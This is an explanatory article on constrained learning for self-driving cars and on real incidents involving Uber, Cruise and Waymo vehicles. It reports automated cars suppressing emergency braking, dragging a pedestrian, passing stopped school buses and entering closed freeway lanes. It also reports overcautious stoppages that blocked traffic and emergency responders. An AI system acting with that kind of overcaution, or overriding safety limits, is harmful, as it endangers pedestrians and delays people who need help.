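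In another test, a simulated robot car circled inside a boundary and received one label per 500-step run. Its average reward was 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run by a car that knew the true cost. Comparing an average with a best run exaggerates the gap, but raising the budget to offset the false alarms did increase the reward. If the designer raises the budget too far, the guarantee no longer holds.

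### Finding the moment that made a drive unacceptable

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives an example in which even the budget is hard to write down. A car may need to leave its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. This can be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed limit on time outside the lane doesn't work. A person could still accept or reject the whole drive, and TraCeS learns from such judgments without being given the cost or the budget.

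After each time step, the program estimates the probability that the drive is still acceptable. Each step multiplies this probability by a factor p between 0 and 1, and the size of the drop determines that step's share of the blame:

P(acceptable) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

cost of step t = −ln p_t

Suppose a drive has four steps with factors of 1, 0.98, 0.25 and 0.99. These multiply to a final probability of 0.24. The costs are 0, 0.02, 1.39 and 0.01, so the third step accounts for 98% of the total. Training adjusts the factors until the final probabilities match the verdicts. A step that is also common in accepted drives, such as joining a motorway, tends to get a factor near 1. The method assumes that nothing the car does later can make a rejected drive acceptable again.

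The designer chooses what share of drives should be acceptable. For 90%, the average total cost must be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit can be stricter than the 90% target. If accepted drives cost nothing and each rejected drive ends with an acceptance probability of 0.01, a rejected drive costs 4.6, so only about 2.3% of drives can be rejected.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks, none of them in road traffic. A script supplied verdicts based on a hidden budget of 25. In the main tests, it gave a verdict every 5 or 20 steps, so the program could narrow down when a run had gone over budget. The program got much less feedback than it would from a label for every step, but much more than from one verdict per drive.

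| Method | Information about the constraint | Tasks within budget | With 1,000 labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | True cost and budget | 7 of 12 | Not applicable |
| Simpler estimator | Verdicts only | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Verdicts only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Without the cap of 1,000, TraCeS used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, and the simpler estimator used 6,000 or 12,000. The results are averages over eight training runs, so some individual policies could still have been over budget. With only 1,000 labelled runs, a two-legged walking robot earned a quarter less reward than with the usual number.

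These counts exclude the labelled data that the researchers used to give the estimator a head start. When they removed the head start on four tasks, TraCeS still stayed within budget but earned less reward. In a small test with real human feedback, a person judged whether a simulated robot fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per training run, TraCeS avoided falls more often than either the simpler estimator or the method of Chirra and colleagues. However, a fall is much easier to recognise than risky overtaking.

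### Limiting the lost performance instead of the harm

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, reverse the usual constraint, which limits harm. In their method, first published in 2020, the designer sets how much task performance the car may give up, and the car minimises side effects within that limit.

The driving test uses a grid with puddles. Crossing a square costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle adds a separate penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Suppose a trip crosses 20 squares, including four puddles, two with pedestrians nearby.

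| Allowance | Where the car slows down | Cost of the trip | Splashing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | One puddle with a pedestrian | 21 | 20 |
| 2 | Both puddles with pedestrians | 22 | 10 |
| 4 | All four puddles | 24 | 0 |

The program can calculate the smallest allowance that avoids all splashing by planning the best trip twice, once with every action available and once without the actions that splash, and taking the difference in cost, which is 4 here. In the researchers' tests, the allowance calculated this way was typically within 15% of the cost of the task.

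The published formula for choosing actions is stricter than it appears from the table. It limits the loss at each step to (1 − γ) times the allowance, where γ is the discount factor for future costs. With the researchers' value of γ = 0.95 and an allowance of 4, the car may lose only 0.2 at any step, but slowing down for a puddle loses 1. Applied literally, the formula would require an allowance of 20 before the car could slow down for one puddle.

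An allowance is useful when some harm is unavoidable. If every road is flooded and the car can't cross a puddle without splashing, a splashing limit of zero keeps it parked. A car with an allowance still makes the trip and splashes as little as it can. But because the method puts the trip first, it is unsuitable for serious harm, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge in their survey. If avoiding a pedestrian would require more than the allowance, the car could hit the pedestrian. A designer could use the allowance for puddles but would need a separate constraint for collisions.

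### Missing labels and labels that cover too much

The allowance method also depends on what people tell the program. A strict evaluator disapproves of every splash, while a lenient one disapproves only of splashes near pedestrians. In both cases, the program penalizes all disapproved actions equally. The table shows the true splashing penalty for the trip above.

| Feedback | Allowance of 2 | Allowance of 4 |
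|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | 10 | 0 |
| Strict | 10 to 20 | 0 |
| Lenient | 10 | 10 |

With strict feedback and an allowance of 2, the car can't tell which puddles matter most. It may slow down for the two with nobody nearby and soak the pedestrians at the others. With lenient feedback, a larger allowance doesn't help, because the program never learns that the smaller splashes are unwanted. Saisubramanian and colleagues found in their experiments that lenient feedback left mild side effects in place, and that strict feedback worked less well when the agent could not avoid every side effect.

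Learning from corrections needed few examples, but it can rule out acceptable actions. When a person stops the car and chooses a different action, the program assumes that every other action in that situation is unacceptable. If the person steers around a puddle, the program learns not to drive through it, even slowly.

The researchers also used demonstrations, and treated any difference between the car's plan and the demonstrator's action as a side effect. The program had no evidence of harm where the demonstrators never went, so it still permitted harmful actions there. CoCoRL errs toward caution instead, excluding any policy whose averages fall outside the demonstrators' range.

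More feedback doesn't help if the program lacks the information needed to interpret it. In another test, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description of its surroundings and let it learn only from its speed. The labels then seemed contradictory, because the same fast move was harmless on a dry square and harmful in a puddle. If such a car slows down everywhere, the 20-square trip costs 40 instead of 24, and if it never slows down, it does all 30 points' worth of splashing. The designer can give the car a way to detect puddles. Otherwise, the researchers suggest changing the surroundings, which on this road would mean draining the puddles.

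## What crashes and stoppages of driverless cars show

A driverless car on a public road is more than a trained policy. It combines sensors, software that classifies objects and predicts their movements, a planner, a detailed map and often people who help remotely. Any of these can cause a crash, so an incident is evidence about what the designers told the car to avoid only where an investigator, a regulator or the company has said the two are connected.

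Raji and Dobbe (2024) doubt that the formal objective is the main problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they compared the categories that Amodei and colleagues proposed with real failures, including fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla cars. They found that investigators seldom blamed a technical malfunction, and more often blamed how companies and drivers used the technology and its safety features. If this is generally true, better cost functions would prevent few accidents.

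### Uber's braking rules

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main account of the crash is the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

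The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and built up to that limit over 1.4 seconds. If braking within these limits couldn't prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow gently instead of braking as hard as it could. This is a real case of exempting unavoidable crashes, which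 removes the reason to brake before one.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 70 km/h, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 8.4 m/s², so the crash was unavoidable under Uber's limit. The car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it would just have stopped in time if its brakes had worked instantly.

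| Response to the emergency | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 56 km/h |
| The same, but with braking that builds up four times as fast | 37 km/h |

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software would still have judged the crash unavoidable and slowed gently. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let braking build up four times as fast and made the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered its maximum testing speed from 72 km/h to 40 km/h.

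Better prediction made more difference than better braking. When Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the car didn't hit the woman. The software recognised her as a pedestrian, predicted that she was crossing and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Raji and Dobbe have a strong case here. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

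But the NTSB separately found that the rule against hard braking in unavoidable crashes had increased the risk of testing on public roads. A company with better risk assessment might have caught that rule, so the faulty specification is still relevant alongside the organisational explanation.

### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 30 km/h and ran over her. It stopped, then started moving again with her underneath.

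Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why. After a collision, the car would either stay put or pull over out of traffic, depending on how the software classified the collision. The software wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timing from two reports Cruise commissioned. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and dragged the woman six metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped only because her body had made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

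The misclassification was the immediate cause, and a mapping error also contributed. But Cruise had designed the pullover to reduce risk and disruption, and let the car begin it before anyone could check whether a person was trapped. Like hard braking by default, pulling over can be a sensible fallback in most situations but dangerous in others. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 16 million to 160 million kilometres. It changed the software so that the car would stay still in the same situation.

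Koopman also criticises how the car drove before the crash. The woman first crossed the Cruise car's lane, and during the 2.6 seconds this took, the car accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h because it predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California law requiring drivers to take care around pedestrians in crosswalks. A cost function that counted only predicted collisions would have allowed the car to accelerate. The woman left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her, and the other driver hit her.

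Organisational failures explain the dragging by the Cruise car less well than they explain what happened at Uber. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and the whole event lasted less than nine seconds. Organisational failures mattered more in the aftermath. Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that the car had dragged the woman, which the law firm it hired blamed on poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the firm's report covers almost none of Cruise's dealings with its owner, General Motors, so it is a limited guide to who was responsible.

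### Waymo's damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) comes closer than the other two accounts to describing a faulty cost. The car could hit a pole that its perception software had given a low "damage score", but only if the pole was in the car's intended path, the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

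Waymo doesn't explain how the software calculates the score. Presumably a low score lets the car drive over something like a plastic bag without braking. If so, giving a low score to a pole has the same effect as a crash penalty that is too small to matter. But a correct map would also have prevented the collision, so the score wasn't the only cause. Waymo updated both the software and the map in all 672 vehicles within about two weeks.

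This filing describes only software and map faults, so it gives little direct support to Raji and Dobbe's objection. The lack of support is weak evidence against them, because manufacturers use a recall form to describe a defect in their equipment, while the NTSB also examines how a company is run. The missing road edge fits another of their points, that mistakes in building and maintaining a system can matter as much as flaws in its theoretical design.

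### Cars that block the road

The best-documented case of excessive caution happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affecting as many as 130,000 customers put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

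Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before crossing. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A check like this can work well for years and then fail suddenly. Suppose remote workers can answer four requests a minute and usually receive one, so cars wait only seconds. If a blackout raises requests to six a minute, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits half an hour.

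Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it first put its cars on the road. It responded to the blackout by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". Raji and Dobbe's objection applies here, because the trouble came from a company procedure that hadn't kept up with the size of the fleet. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking one another, so clearing them could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

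Other stoppages have delayed emergency services. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped across a road on 1 March 2026 and temporarily blocked responders on their way to a mass shooting. A police officer moved it. According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo cars at least six times in the months before late March. In one case, a car near a fire beside a motorway couldn't get past slowed traffic even with remote help, and a highway patrol officer drove it away about 30 minutes after the call.

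An excessive constraint may not have caused these stoppages. In a July 2026 letter to developers, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It blamed the cars' inability to detect emergency scenes and respond appropriately, and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. A car that doesn't recognise an emergency scene may stop in the wrong place even if its rules are sensible.

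### Changing the cars to be more assertive

Waymo had already decided that its cars were too passive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that passive cars become disruptive and that the company had needed to make them "confidently assertive" to expand in San Francisco. One passenger told Bindley that her car had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while someone unloaded furniture.

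Ludwick gives almost the same example as the delivery van in the narrow street. Traffic rules forbid crossing a double yellow line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. If a stopped delivery truck blocks the lane, a human driver goes around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Waymo fixed this case of over-constraint by letting one rule override another in particular circumstances.

The passenger was pleased with the change, although she said the cars sometimes pass closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. A pedestrian was less happy about a car that started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific incidents, so the new policy may not have caused these.

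Waymo has also made its cars more cautious where they were too likely to keep driving. It recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that an empty car encountered such a flood on 20 April on a road with a 64 km/h speed limit. Waymo tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather the same day. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so a rule to stop for any standing water wouldn't be a good replacement.

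### When the wrong rule takes priority

A rule against getting in the way can lead to dangerous driving. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. The software included a feature to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, such as buses. If it calculated that a waiting car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, it could make the car move.

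Of these incidents, this one gives the clearest evidence about a specification, because Waymo says the software gave priority to the wrong rule. The feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software began to classify Waymo's own cars as impeding buses. A fault in the ranking of two rules can therefore stay hidden until another component changes.

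Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. It knew of 12 police citations but no collisions. The fix may not have been enough, since Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator later opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents had happened after the update. People can make the same mistake. According to Blasting News, the NTSB found that a remote worker had told a Waymo car to continue past a school bus with its lights flashing. That incident supports Raji and Dobbe better than the recall does, because the software was following a person's advice.

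Waymo's cars have also driven into closed freeway lanes. The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: failing to recognise a construction zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) quotes the company's account of the incidents, and only the seven in the San Francisco Bay Area are evidence of a wrong priority. On 18 May 2026, seven cars there drove between cones into closed lanes because the software had put avoiding other hazards first. In six cases in Phoenix that April, the cars did not recognise ramp closures.

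Waymo paused its freeway service and later resumed it, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

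Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. For now, it is dealing with closed lanes by keeping the cars off freeways. This meets the safety requirement by giving up the useful activity, as a parked car does. Rivers also reports a second recall on the same day, for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

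Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's latest figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. A year earlier, when the cars had driven 160 million kilometres without a human driver, Bindley reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and also found that the crash rate per mile was falling. The number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, because the company had put many more cars on the road.

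Crash rates leave out much of what worried the regulators. The school-bus and closed-lane incidents in Waymo's recalls involved no collisions, so they don't count towards the crash rate, however close a car came to a child or a road worker. A blocked ambulance doesn't count either, even if a patient dies as a result. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving, but also disrupt emergency responses and have had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A designer whose cost function counted only collisions would miss the same problems.
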